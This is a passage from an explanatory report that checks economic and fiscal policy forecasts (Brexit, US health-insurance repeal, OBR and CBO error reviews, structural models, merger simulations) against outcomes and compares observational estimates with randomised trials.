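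After the vote, the Bank of England eased monetary policy, and the government waited until March 2017 to begin the formal process of leaving the EU. These choices may explain part of the remaining gap.

The long-run forecasts are harder to judge because economists disagree about how large the actual effect has been. Before the Brexit referendum, published estimates of the long-run loss averaged about 4% of GDP. *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, 2025) estimates the actual loss in two ways. The first compares Britain's GDP per person with that of 33 other countries. Britain's grew by 4% between the referendum and early 2025. Depending on how the other countries are weighted, the comparison implies that this left it 6% to 10% lower than it would have been without Brexit, with a central figure of 8%. One of the highest estimates gives 61% of the weight to the fast-growing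 United States, while the lowest favours large, nearby European economies.

Their second method used a survey of about 7,000 firms to compare those that had depended heavily on the EU for sales, supplies or staff with those that had not, before and after the vote. This gave a loss of 6%. The comparison of countries may pick up other differences between them, such as how the pandemic affected each one. The comparison of firms assumes that businesses with no ties to the EU lost nothing, though their customers may have had less to spend.

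Other economists put the loss lower. Jessop, in *What the NBER gets wrong on the 'Economic Impact of Brexit'*, accepts that Brexit may have done some harm but calls the claim of a loss as high as 8% "almost entirely wrong". The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official forecaster, assumed in 2020 that GDP would be 2.7% lower by 2025 and 4% lower eventually, according to a parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament. This forecasting assumption is not independent evidence, but the OBR has seen no reason to change it.

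A pre-referendum forecast of a 4% loss therefore looks about right, too low by a third or too low by half, depending on the estimate. Bloom and colleagues, who put the loss after five years at 4% to 6%, find that the forecasts were accurate over that period but too optimistic over ten years. They first estimated that business investment fell by 12% to 18%, then narrowed the range to 12% to 13% in a revised version of the paper. A forecast of 14% to 20% would have overlapped with the first range but not the second.

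### A repeal that failed and the part of it that passed

In early 2017, Republicans in the US Congress wanted to repeal the Affordable Care Act, a rare case of a proposal that failed as a whole but succeeded in part. The 2010 act, often called Obamacare, subsidised private insurance, expanded the public programme Medicaid and fined most people who went without coverage. The CBO estimated that repeal would leave 18 million more people uninsured in the first year, 27 million once the Medicaid expansion ended and 32 million within a decade, as reported in AJMC's *CBO Finds Obamacare Repeal Would Leave 18M Without Coverage, Premiums to Soar*. The Senate rejected repeal that summer, so those forecasts could not be checked against outcomes.

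In December 2017, however, Congress abolished the fine from 2019 onwards. The CBO had analysed this step separately, estimating in December 2016 that ending the requirement to have insurance would leave 16 million more people uninsured, according to HealthExec. *Repealing the Individual Health Insurance Mandate*, published by the CBO in November 2017, put the figure at 4 million in 2019 and 13 million in 2027. A few months later the agency cut its estimate by another third, Inside Health Policy reported, which implies about 9 million.

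The estimate fell by almost half in about a year and a half. The fine was still in force, so the economists had no outcome to learn from. They had only updated their other figures and their view of how people respond to a fine. An 80% interval around the original estimate of 16 million should probably have included 9 million.

Later evidence suggests that the November figure was too high. In February 2026 the CBO projected that over 35 million people would be uninsured in 2028, 33% more than in 2025, according to The Century Foundation's *CBO Reaffirms Forecast of a Dramatic Reduction in Health Coverage in 2026*. That puts the 2025 number at about 26 or 27 million. If abolishing the fine had added 13 million, only about 13 or 14 million Americans would have been uninsured in 2025 with the fine still in place, a far smaller share of the population than the country has ever recorded.

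One weakness of this argument is that Congress made insurance subsidies more generous in 2021. Some people who would have bought insurance in 2025 only to avoid a fine may have bought it anyway because it had become cheap. The fine would then have mattered less in 2025 than under the 2017 rules, which the CBO had to assume would continue. Its forecast could therefore have been more accurate if those rules had stayed in place.

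If the CBO overestimated how many people would drop coverage once they no longer faced a fine, its estimate of 18 million for the first year of full repeal was probably too high as well, because much of that year's effect would have come from ending the fine. The error is weak evidence about Medicaid losses, because people removed from Medicaid would have lost coverage whether or not they wanted to keep it. It also can't simply be subtracted from the total of 32 million, because someone who would have dropped insurance after the fine ended might also have dropped it when the subsidy ended, and the CBO would count that person only once.

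A better test of the other parts is under way. Brookings' *New CBO estimates show 2025 reconciliation bill would have impacts similar in magnitude to 2017 ACA repeal bills* describes a House bill that would weaken the subsidies and Medicaid without repealing most of the act. An amended version became law in July 2025, and surveys over the next few years will show how many people lose coverage as it takes effect.

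### What the forecasters found when they checked themselves

Both the CBO and the OBR publish regular reviews of their errors. CBO (2026) covers the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, and the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) covers the year to March 2025. The forecasts below date from June 2024 and March 2024 respectively:

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US federal revenue | $4.9 trillion | $5.2 trillion |
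| US federal spending | $6.9 trillion | $7.0 trillion |
| UK real GDP growth | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| UK inflation | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| UK government borrowing | £87 billion | £152 billion |

The CBO's revenue error was 6%, the same as its average since 1983, and its spending error was 2%, slightly smaller than its usual 3%. Revenue and spending were both higher than forecast, so the errors partly cancelled, and the deficit forecast missed by 0.7% of GDP, compared with an average of 1.1%. The cancellation was more extreme in the OBR's main scenario from July 2020, which put borrowing in 2024–25 at £116 billion. That was £36 billion too low, because spending was £216 billion higher than in the scenario while tax and other receipts were £180 billion higher.

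Neither review isolates errors in estimating the effects of policy. When Congress passes a law after a forecast, the CBO adds its original estimate of the law's cost to the forecast before measuring the forecast's accuracy. Any error in that estimate is combined with errors from other sources, such as misjudging the stock market. The OBR also enters later policy changes at their original estimated cost, so any error in those estimates is recorded under another category.

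The OBR tried to check one effect directly. In October 2024 the British government announced £60 billion of additional annual spending and £25 billion of additional taxes. The OBR estimated that the package would raise GDP by 0.6% in 2025–26, but some economists argued that its multipliers were too low. Growth in 2025 was 1.4%, compared with a forecast of 2.0%, a shortfall about as large as the boost the OBR had expected from the package. The OBR concluded that its multipliers were unlikely to have been too low.

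The identity at the start implies that the critics could still be right if the OBR's baseline was too optimistic by more than 0.6 points. The OBR lists several reasons it might have been, including American trade policy, energy prices and a shutdown at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. But its forecasts of growth a year ahead usually miss by only a little over 0.3 points, so a baseline error that large would be unusual. The OBR's conclusion is reasonable, but one year is weak evidence, and the OBR itself says a firm verdict is very difficult without a counterfactual.

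In January 2025 the CBO forecast that the US economy would grow by 1.9% between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. President Trump then raised tariffs sharply, and in September the CBO cut its forecast to 1.4%. American Action Forum's *How CBO's Latest Economic Projections Compare to Other Forecasts* attributes the cut to tariffs and lower immigration, while CRFB's *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028* attributes it mainly to tariffs. The quarterly figures in the White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) imply that the economy grew by about 2%, more than either forecast.

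The tariffs may still have done harm. If they and lower immigration took half a point off growth, as the revision implied, the economy would have grown by about 2.5% without them. That is possible. The CBO notes, for example, that by September 2025 the companies in the S&P 500 were worth 30% more than when it prepared its June 2024 forecast. Actual growth is also uncertain. In the first quarter of 2025, GDP fell at an annual rate of 0.6%, while gross domestic income, which should equal GDP, rose at 1.0%.

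A policy change can also look like a forecasting failure, as it did with the tariffs. Customs duties brought in $195 billion in fiscal 2025, compared with the $76 billion the CBO projected in January. Almost all of that gap arose because the CBO assumes in its projections that tariff rates won't change.

### How large an effect error has to be

National outcomes can reveal an error in a policy's forecast effect only if the error is large compared with the usual error in the baseline forecast, or if there are many cases. The OBR's standard tax multiplier implies that a tax cut of about £9 billion, or 0.3% of British GDP, raises GDP by 0.1% in its first year. Suppose the true effect is twice as large and the OBR makes the same mistake every time. Its ordinary errors in forecasting growth have a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting the mistake at the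 usual 5% significance level would then require about 125 independent cases, which would take more than a century at one growth figure a year. If the error in the effect were 0.6 points, four cases would be enough.

Most proposals that a ministry considers are closer to the first example than the second. An AI model that forecast next year's GDP as well as the OBR would therefore have shown that it could forecast baselines, but it could still be wrong by a factor of two about the effect of nearly every tax or training scheme it assessed. Testing its forecasts of effects requires a comparison that removes the baseline, such as Blanchard and Leigh's comparison of countries that made different cuts, and a record of the effect it forecast, separate from the outcome. The European Commission published its forecasts in pairs, which provided such a record, and Górnicka and colleagues needed it to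 find out what the Commission's forecasters believed.

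## How close did economic models come when an untried policy was later tried?

Economists have compared forecasts of untried changes with what later happened. The changes were a commuter railway, a school subsidy, a new way of assigning school places, and company mergers. Most of the forecasts came from *structural models*, which describe people's preferences and the constraints they face, such as income and prices. The economist estimates preferences from the choices people already make under different constraints, then changes the constraints to match the policy and calculates what the same people would choose.

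### Predicting a subsidy that nobody has received

Suppose school is free and a government is considering paying parents to send their children. No family has ever received such a payment, so past data contain no responses to it. Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs*, address this by treating the wage a child gives up by attending as a price of school, one that already varies.

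Let y be a family's monthly income apart from the child's earnings, w the wage the child could earn, and s a number that is 1 if the child goes to school and 0 if the child works. A subsidy τ for attending school gives the family this much to spend:

c = y + w(1 − s) + τs = (y + τ) + (w − τ)(1 − s)

The right-hand side is the budget of an unsubsidised family whose income is higher by τ and whose child's wage is lower by τ. In Todd and Wolpin's data from rural Mexico, the median family income was 660 pesos a month and the median wage for a labourer, their measure of what a child could earn, was 550. With a subsidy of 200 pesos, a family at both medians would have 860 pesos if the child went to school and 1,210 if the child worked. An unsubsidised family with an income of 860 and a child's wage of 350 would have the same two options. If 80% of unsubsidised families at the medians send their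 children to school today, and 86% of those with an income of 860 and a child's wage of 350 do, the predicted effect of the subsidy is 6 percentage points.

This calculation doesn't need a formula for preferences, but it does need assumptions. Families facing low child wages must value school about as much as families facing high ones. Parents must respond to the subsidy as they would to any other money. Children must either study or work, because if they can also stay at home, the budget can't be rearranged in the same way and the economist has to assume a specific formula. The data must also include suitable families for comparison. Wages in the villages started at 330 pesos, so a subsidy of 300 would require a comparison with families facing a wage of 250, and there were none.

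In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave a more general reason to distrust forecasts about new policies, now known as the *Lucas critique*. Statistical relationships in past data depend on how people behaved under the old policy, and people may behave differently under a new one. For example, parents may take a child out of school when children's wages are high and send the child back when wages fall. Their response to those temporary changes could be a poor guide to how they would respond to a permanent subsidy. To address the critique, a modeler has to estimate something the policy doesn't change, such as preferences, and recalculate everything it does change, including people's expectations.

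### Correct totals with offsetting errors

Mexico introduced a subsidy of this kind, PROGRESA, in 1997. The government assigned it by lot, with 320 villages in the programme and 186 serving as controls. Todd and Wolpin predicted its effect on enrolment using only the control villages, then compared their predictions with the trial's results, in percentage points:

| | Effect in the trial | Predicted effect |
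|---|---|---|
| Boys aged 12–13 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| Boys aged 14–15 | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| All boys aged 12–15 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Girls aged 12–13 | 7.7 | 6.8 |
| Girls aged 14–15 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| All girls aged 12–15 | 11.3 | 8.9 |

Todd and Wolpin conclude that the predictions usually come within 30% of the trial's results. That holds for three of the six rows, but for only one of the four age groups. The prediction for all boys is close because two errors offset each other: the model missed the effect on younger boys entirely and predicted more than three times the actual effect on older ones. The model correctly predicted that girls would respond more than boys, and older girls most of all. Some of the misses may be noise, since each age group had only about 200 control children, which gives their average enrolment a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points.

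The best-known success of structural forecasting also involved errors that cancelled. In the early 1970s, before San Francisco's BART railway opened, the economist Daniel McFadden surveyed commuters and modelled how they chose between existing ways of getting to work. The model treated each way of travelling as a bundle of attributes such as cost, waiting time and distance to the nearest stop. It could therefore include a railway that did not exist yet as one more bundle. In the *multinomial logit* model that McFadden developed, a traveller who attaches value Vⱼ to option j chooses it with probability

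P(j) = exp(Vⱼ) / Σ exp(Vₖ)

where the sum runs over all the options. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team predicted 6.3%, and the figure in 1975 was 6.2%.

McFadden later wrote in Access Magazine that the team had to some extent been "right for the wrong reasons". It overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would still take the bus once BART was running. The second error fits a known weakness of the logit formula. Suppose half of commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the city adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The drivers should keep driving, but the formula puts a third of commuters on each option, because a new option always takes the same proportion of customers from every existing one. If a railway is more like a bus than a car, the formula will overestimate how many people stay on the bus.

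### Boston's school reform

Families in Boston rank the public schools they want, and an algorithm assigns the places. Until 2013, most of a family's options came from one of three large zones. For 2014, the city adopted a plan that based each family's list of options on their home address. For a typical applicant to K1, the younger of two kindergarten grades, the new list dropped 16 schools, kept 9 and added 3. Pathak and Shi published forecasts in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* (2014), before families made their choices. Their later paper, *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work* (2018), compares those forecasts with the actual results.

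They estimated a logit model from the rankings families had submitted under the old plan. These rankings are unusually good evidence of preferences because the algorithm gives families no reason to misstate what they want. For comparison, they also used a simple rule that required no estimation. Under this rule, families rank a child's current school or a sibling's school first, then prefer schools in a better official tier, then nearer ones.

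Pathak and Shi forecast three outcomes for both kindergarten grades in 14 neighbourhoods: the chance of getting into a good school, the distance to school and the number of children left without a place. That makes 84 forecasts, each with a 95% interval. The logit model's intervals contained 47 of the 84 outcomes, or 56%, and the simple rule's contained 45. The outcomes are far from independent, but the intervals were clearly too narrow.

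Most of the error came from forecasting who would apply. Pathak and Shi expected 1,482 children already in the school system to apply for K2, the older grade, with a standard error of 30. In fact 2,051 applied, 19 standard errors more than predicted. Pathak and Shi had partly misunderstood how the district handles continuing pupils. A different office had also changed an English test, so only 15% of K2 applicants qualified for English-learner programmes instead of the predicted 31%. When Pathak and Shi reran the model with the actual applicants, its error for the number of children without a place fell by about two-thirds in both grades. But the intervals also became narrower, so they still contained only 52 of the 84 outcomes.

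The reform also allowed a direct check of the assumption that preferences stay the same under a new policy. When Pathak and Shi estimated the model again from choices made after the reform, the share of first choices it got wrong fell only from 54% to 49% in K1 and from 32% to 31% in K2, so the old preferences predicted choices nearly as well as the new ones. The test was fairly undemanding, though, because more than 90% of families' first choices under the new plan were schools they could already have chosen under the old one.

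### Mergers

A company that raises its prices loses customers to its rivals. If it buys one of those rivals, it keeps the customers who switch to that rival's products, so it has more reason to raise prices. A *merger simulation* estimates from past sales how customers switch between brands, then calculates the most profitable prices once both companies have the same owner. Competition authorities use merger simulations to help decide which mergers to challenge.

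The accuracy of merger simulations varies widely from one merger to another. *Does Merger Simulation Work* examines a merger of Swedish painkiller companies. A simulation made during the official investigation predicted that the merging firms would raise prices by 34%, and they raised them by 42% in absolute terms and 35% in relative terms. But in a study of airline mergers by Craig Peters (cited in Werden, Froeb and Scheffman's 2004 paper *A Daubert Discipline for Merger Simulation*), simulations underpredicted the price effects. Hosken and Weinberg simulated two mergers and ranked their price effects in the wrong order.

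The largest test is *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues, 2026), which compares simulated and actual price changes for 101 mergers of consumer-goods companies. The simulated changes were typically too large, but full simulations identified the mergers with large price changes better than simpler approximations or rules based on market structure did.

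All 101 mergers went ahead, which may explain some of the overprediction. Bhattacharya and Illanes estimate in *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement* that American authorities act as if they challenge mergers they expect to raise prices by more than about 5% or 6%. A merger with a large simulated price increase is therefore more likely to go through if the authorities have a reason, such as expected cost savings, to think the simulated increase is too high. Simulations might have been more accurate for the mergers the authorities blocked, but there are no post-merger prices to check them against.

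### Scoring a forecast by the decision it leads to

A forecast can be badly wrong about the size of every effect and still lead to the right decision. Suppose a ministry has money for one of two programmes that cost the same:

| | Benefit per person, job-search help | Benefit per person, training | Average error | Ministry's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | $300 | $200 | | |
| Forecaster A | $240 | $260 | $60 | Training |
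| Forecaster B | $900 | $500 | $450 | Job-search help |

Forecaster A is much more accurate, but following A's advice costs the public $100 per person. Which forecaster is more useful depends on the decision the ministry faces. If each programme costs $400 per person and the ministry could also fund neither, A would correctly advise against both, while B would recommend job-search help, which would lose $100 per person. Merger simulations resemble forecaster B. They are useful for deciding which mergers to investigate first, but an authority that compared the simulated price increases with a 5% limit would probably block some harmless mergers.

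Gechter, Samii and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference*, turn this idea into a formal score. Their example is a government that must decide which children to offer a school grant, using a trial from another country and data on its own families before any grant existed. Each forecasting method produces a rule π(W), which is 1 if the method would offer the grant to a child with characteristics W and 0 otherwise. The difference in value between two methods' rules is

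Δ = E[(π₁(W) − π₂(W)) × (effect(W) − cost(W))]

The first bracket is zero for every child on whom the methods agree, so only disagreements count. The effect comes from a later trial in the country itself, so this differs from using trials to check estimates of programmes already running.

Gechter and colleagues apply the score to Morocco, with Mexico's PROGRESA as the earlier trial. They value an additional year of school at about $1,000. A year's grant costs 9% to 15% of that, depending on the child's age, and the government also pays it for children who would have gone to school anyway. In the Mexican trial, 96% of eight-year-old boys were enrolled without the grant and 97% with it. At Moroccan costs, for every 100 boys of that age, the government would spend the value of 12 additional years of school to gain one. Among 14-year-old boys, enrolment rose from 60% to 74%, so the government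 would spend the value of about 11 years to gain 14, and the grant would be worthwhile.

They compared four methods, and also a policy of offering the grant to everyone. Values are in percentage points of enrolment after subtracting costs:

| Method | Share of children offered the grant | Value compared with the first method |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican effects by age and sex | 13% | |
| Machine learning on the Mexican trial | 38% | −1.8 |
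| Flexible wage-and-income model, similar to Todd and Wolpin's | 45% | −4.6 |
| Detailed model of schooling decisions over time | 0.1% | −0.4 |
| Offer it to everyone | 100% | −6.5 |

The standard errors are all about one point, so the simple extrapolation by age and sex and the detailed model are effectively tied for best. Gechter and colleagues suspect that the machine-learning method picked up quirks of the Mexican programme that did not apply in Morocco. They call the results preliminary because they cover only one pair of countries, while the team had collected data from seven programmes. The two programmes also differed. According to *Transfer Estimates for Causal Effects across Heterogeneous Sites* (2023), PROGRESA paid families only if their children attended school, whereas Morocco's programme tested a nudge.

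Two methods can also get the same decision score while leading to very different policies. Here, one method would have offered the grant to about one child in eight and the other to almost nobody, but the grant was so close to breaking even for the children in question that the choice hardly mattered. The score also depends on what the government values. Offering the grant to everyone raises enrolment by 3.5 points more than the age-and-sex rule does, so a minister who ignored costs would prefer that option, even though it is at the bottom of the table. Decision scores cannot replace a test of calibration because they ignore stated uncertainty. An AI adviser that put the probability that a grant was worthwhile at 51% would get the same score as one that put it at 99%.

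In Boston, the two kinds of scoring ranked the methods differently. For access to good schools in K2, the simple rule's forecasts had a slightly smaller error than the logit model's. But when Pathak and Shi used both to compare eight plans that the city had considered, the simple rule put 35% of the pairs in the wrong order and the logit model 23%. Because most of the plans never took effect, they judged the order against a logit model fitted to later data, a benchmark that favours the logit model.

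### Which tests become known

Successful forecasts are more likely to become famous. McFadden's forecast was accurate to a tenth of a percentage point, but forecasts for American urban railways were generally poor. According to *Scaling the Summit* in Transfers Magazine, a 1989 study by Don Pickrell of all ten federally funded rail projects then in operation found that forecast ridership exceeded actual ridership by an average of 65%.

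Luck can also produce a success if enough people try. If ten teams each have a 20% chance of coming close by accident, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. A single economist can raise the odds in the same way by trying ten versions of a model after the outcome is known. Reports on PROGRESA's effects on enrolment had been available since 2000, six years before Todd and Wolpin's paper. Todd and Wolpin may well have tried only one version, but readers can't check.

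How accurate a simulation looks also depends on which mergers it is tested on. In *The Effect of Mergers on Consumer Prices*, Ashenfelter and Hosken (2008) chose five mergers that had looked especially likely to cause problems, and found that four led to some price increases. Bhattacharya and Illanes studied a comprehensive set of consumer-goods mergers and found an average price effect between −0.6% and 1.0%. A simulation that always predicted a moderate increase would look much more accurate on the first set than on the second.

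Publishing forecasts in advance prevents economists from choosing a model after seeing the results. Pathak and Shi believe that theirs was the first study since BART, about four decades earlier, to publish a choice model's predictions before a reform and then check them. They also hypothesized in advance that the logit model would beat the simple rule in both grades, but it did so in K1 and not in K2. The logit model beat the rule in both grades when they used the actual applicants, and without the earlier publication they could have reported only that result.

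## Can estimates made without an experiment reproduce randomised trials?

Few economists have published a forecast of a reform and then checked it. Randomised trials supply many more cases in which a programme's effect is roughly known. Since the 1980s economists have used these trials to test *observational estimates*, which are estimates of a programme's effect from data in which nobody assigned it at random. Unlike a forecaster, the analyst already has the participants' outcomes, but still has to estimate how they would have fared without the programme.

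### LaLonde's test

The economist Robert LaLonde introduced the test in 1986. An American employment programme, the National Supported Work Demonstration, had randomly assigned places among women on welfare and among men who were former addicts, former offenders or high-school dropouts. LaLonde replaced the trial's control group with people from two national surveys and compared them with the people who had got a place. He adjusted for differences between the groups using the standard methods of the time, then checked whether his estimates matched the trial's.

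LaLonde (1986) usually did not reproduce a trial's results when he replaced its control group with people from surveys. Imbens and Xu (2024) report in *LaLonde (1986) after Nearly Four Decades* that the trial showed gains in yearly earnings of about $886 for men and $851 for women. The estimates from survey comparisons varied widely, and many were large and negative, so an official who relied on one might have closed a useful programme in the belief that it cut participants' pay. Checking how well each model fitted the data would not have helped the official choose a better one.

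The main problem was that the surveys contained few people like the participants. The men in the programme had earned about $3,100 in 1975, compared with $13,700 and $19,100 for the men in the two surveys. Only 17% of the men in the programme were married, compared with 71% and 87% in the surveys. A regression can still extrapolate from well-paid married men to unemployed dropouts, but the estimate then depends on the fitted line being right where there is hardly any data.

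In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reported that they could recover the effect from the same data after all. They estimated each man's *propensity score*, the probability that someone with his recorded characteristics would participate, and discarded survey members who scored lower than every participant. They also kept only the 185 of the 297 participants whose 1974 earnings were known, which let them adjust for two years of past earnings instead of one. The trial's effect in this group was $1,794, and their estimates came close. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd replied in 2005 that this success depended on which participants and variables the analyst included.

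Imbens and Xu reanalysed the data with modern methods and found that the methods mostly gave similar estimates once the comparison group resembled the participants closely enough. But these estimates often differed from the trial's result. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence of accuracy if they all lack the same information. The same applies to AI models, since five models that give the same figure may have learned it from the same flawed studies.

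A *placebo test* is more informative. It applies the method to an outcome that the programme cannot have changed, such as earnings before it began, and checks whether the estimated effect is near zero. The LaLonde data failed this test, but data on lottery players passed, probably because a draw largely decided who won and the researchers knew more about each player's past. Imbens and Xu conclude that observational methods can sometimes reproduce a trial, and that analysts now have better ways to tell when they do.

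### Many trials

A single trial cannot show whether a method's error was typical. In 2003, Steven Glazerman and two co-authors reviewed a dozen comparisons like LaLonde's, all from training, welfare and employment programmes. The observational estimates were sometimes close to the trial results but often differed by enough to matter for policy.

In a similar but larger test in medicine, the RCT-DUPLICATE project used American insurance claims to imitate about 30 drug trials. Its results agreed best with the trials when the claims data let researchers closely copy a trial's design, with similar patients, treatments and outcomes. Some disagreements between observational studies and trials therefore arise because the two estimated different effects. If a trial follows patients for three years and the insurance records cover only one, the results can differ even if neither study is biased.

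Most of this research tested whether observational estimates are unbiased, and usually found that they are not. That finding is of little use to an official who has an observational estimate but no trial, and who needs to know how large the bias tends to be. A bias of $500 hardly matters if the estimated gain is $10,000, but it could reverse the conclusion if the estimated gain is $400. A collection of trials can show the typical size of the bias.

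### Measuring the bias

Let τ be a programme's true effect, B the bias of the observational estimate, and e and u the sampling errors of the estimate and the trial. Then:

estimate = τ + B + e

trial = τ + u

gap = estimate − trial = B + e − u

The true effect, which nobody knows, drops out of the gap. If the three remaining terms are unrelated to each other, their variances add up, so

Var(B) = Var(gap) − Var(e) − Var(u)

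Suppose a ministry has observational estimates of how various training schemes affected yearly earnings, and also a trial of each scheme with different participants. The differences between the observational and trial estimates average zero and have a standard deviation of $900. The typical sampling error is $700 for the trials and $200 for the observational estimates, which cover many more people. The variance of the bias in the observational estimates is therefore 900² − 700² − 200² = 280,000, which gives a standard deviation of about $529. The trials' sampling error accounts for about 60% of the variance in the differences.

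The ministry now estimates that another scheme, which has had no trial, raised earnings by $1,500. The sampling error is again $200. The trials' noise is irrelevant to this estimate, but the bias is not, so the standard error is √(529² + 200²), or about $566. If the errors follow a bell curve, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard errors each way:

| What the analyst counts as error | Standard error | 80% interval |
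|---|---|---|
| Sampling error only | $200 | $1,500 ± $256 |
| Sampling error and bias | $566 | $1,500 ± $725 |
| The whole gap, including the trials' noise | $900 | $1,500 ± $1,153 |

The first interval is much too narrow. The last is too wide, because it blames the estimate for errors in the trials.

The subtraction is imprecise unless there are many trials. With 37, the standard error of the variance of the gaps is about 24% of its value of 810,000, or 191,000. That is about two-thirds of the 280,000 left after subtraction. If the variance of the gaps were one standard error lower or higher, the standard deviation of the bias would be about $300 or $690, and the 80% interval would be ±$460 or ±$920.

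### Forty-four trials in developing countries

*How Much Should We Trust Observational Estimates?* (Bernard, Bryan and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to 44 trials of development programmes in which some people declined the programme they were offered. This allowed an observational and an experimental estimate to be calculated from the same data. In the simplest design, the observational estimate compares people who accepted the offer with people who declined it, after adjusting for their other characteristics. The experimental estimate takes the difference in average outcomes between everyone who got an offer and everyone who did not, then divides it by the share of offers that were accepted. If offers raise average income by $50 and half of the people accept, the programme must have raised the income of those who accepted by an average of $100, provided that an offer does nothing for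 people who decline it.

To avoid tuning their estimates to match the trials, Bernard and colleagues used machine-learning software on its default settings to select the variables to adjust for. Each study had over 400 candidate variables on average.

The average bias of their best method was −0.047 standard deviations of the outcome, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the bias varied from study to study with a standard deviation of 0.161. If every estimate were too high by the same amount, an analyst could subtract it. Here the errors went both ways, so the only remedy was a wider interval:

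estimate − μ ± z × √(σ² + s² + τ_B²)

Here μ is the average bias, s is the standard error of that average, σ is the estimate's own sampling error and τ_B is the standard deviation of the bias. The multiplier z is 1.28 for an 80% interval and 1.96 for a 95% one. More participants reduce only σ. With s at about 0.035, even an infinitely large observational study would have a standard error of 0.165 and a 95% interval of about ±0.32. Researchers in many fields, including health, regard an effect of 0.2 as large. Bernard and colleagues calculate that a trial with only 148 people should be more precise than the infinite observational study, if everyone complied with their assignment.

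Ordinary 95% intervals contained the trial's estimate only 70% of the time, though noise in the trials probably accounts for part of that shortfall. The widened intervals were close to calibrated, containing the trial's estimate 94% of the time. But widening them reduced the share of observational estimates that were statistically significant from 23% to 4.2%, so most of the new intervals were too wide to show whether a programme had any effect.

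### Digital twins from tax records

Much better data can reduce the bias. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, linked the records of 105,216 participants in American training and employment programmes to income tax data on 327 million adults. They tested their estimates against 37 trials of 24 programmes, which ran between 2000 and 2019 and included 21,092 participants.

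For each trial, the researchers trained a machine-learning model on people of similar age in the same counties who had not taken part in the programme. The model learned to predict later earnings from five years of work history, industry, family circumstances and neighbourhood. The researchers then used it to predict what each participant would have earned without the programme. They used a second model, which estimated who was likely to enrol, to correct the first model's average errors for people resembling the participants. The estimated effect is the participants' actual average earnings two to five years after enrolment, minus the corrected prediction. The models never used data from the trials' control groups.

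Some estimates were very close to the trial results. For Year Up United, which gives disadvantaged young adults classroom training and an internship, the method estimated a gain of $10,116 a year, compared with $9,627 in the trial. For subsidised jobs in Los Angeles, it estimated $1,913, compared with $2,004 in the trial. Across all 37 trials, the correlation between the method's estimates and the trial results was 0.93.

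The model missed the sharp fall in earnings that many adults experienced in the year they enrolled. People often seek training because they have just lost a job, and the model could not predict that from earlier tax records. In the trials, the control group's earnings also fell and then recovered, so the error had largely disappeared by the second year. An evaluation of the enrolment year alone would have been misleading.

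By the older standard the method fails, since a statistical test firmly rejects the idea that it is unbiased in every trial. Chetty and colleagues therefore estimated the size of the bias. Their calculation differs from the ministry's in one respect. The estimate and the trial use the same participants, so any luck in the participants' earnings affects both equally and cancels out of the gap. Only the errors in the two comparison figures remain to be subtracted:

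| | Typical size |
|---|---|
| Gap between estimate and trial | $2,333 |
| Sampling error in the control group's average earnings | $1,366 |
| Sampling error in the predicted earnings | $795 |
| Bias, √(2,333² − 1,366² − 795²) | about $1,717 |

Subtracting the full sampling errors of the trial ($2,126) and the estimate ($1,465) would have given an impossible negative variance. Anyone who uses the method has to check which errors the two estimates share.

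The "typical size" of the bias is a root mean square, so it includes the average bias as well as the variation around it. Bernard and colleagues subtract the average bias from each new estimate, but Chetty and colleagues don't, because a programme's score would then depend on how other programmes had done. Chetty and colleagues' estimates were on average $569 lower than the trials', so not subtracting that average makes their intervals slightly wider than necessary.

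### Where the improvement came from

Chetty and colleagues also ran LaLonde's regression on all 37 trials, then changed the data and the model in turn. The figures are the typical bias after removing sampling noise:

| Information about each person | Linear model, survey-sized sample | Linear model, population-scale sample | Flexible model, survey-sized sample | Flexible model, population-scale sample |
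|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to LaLonde's | $4,485 | $3,746 | $3,397 | $3,279 |
| Expanded | $3,365 | $2,698 | $2,769 | $1,717 |

The population-scale samples also contain closer matches on age and county, which mattered more than sample size for the linear model with LaLonde's variables. Without the closer matching, the same regression on a large sample had a typical bias of $4,250. No single improvement brought the bias below the trials' own error of $2,126, but the combination did. Work history was the most useful information. A model that used only work history had a typical bias of $3,822, compared with more than $10,000 for one that used only demographic details or only place of residence.

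A large dataset does not prevent bias if it omits whatever determines who gets the treatment. Chetty and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook advertising by Gordon and co-authors, which found substantial bias despite a huge dataset. Facebook decided who saw each advertisement partly by using bidding information that the researchers could not observe.

### As accurate as a trial?

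Chetty and colleagues call an observational method a "digital twins" estimator if its typical total error is no larger than that of the trials. Their own estimator has an error of $2,073, slightly below the trials' $2,126, after accounting for the larger number of participants that observational records usually cover. With the same participants as the trials, its error is $2,257. Each of these figures has a standard error of about $400 or more, so the differences are too small to show which method is more accurate.

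Trials and observational studies are not interchangeable, even when they are equally accurate on average. A ministry can get a more precise answer by running a larger trial, but adding participants to an observational study does not reduce its bias. However, a trial of one programme is often several years old and from another city, and Chetty and colleagues find that effects vary a good deal between sites and years.

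Estimates with an error of $2,073 can distinguish Year Up United from a programme that does nothing, but they can't do this for many ordinary schemes. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 80% interval around an estimated gain of $1,500 would run from about −$1,200 to $4,200. An effect of $400, the forecast for the universal training voucher, could not be distinguished from zero. The ministry in the invented case, with its interval of ±$725, had much better evidence than the best real study of American training programmes provides.

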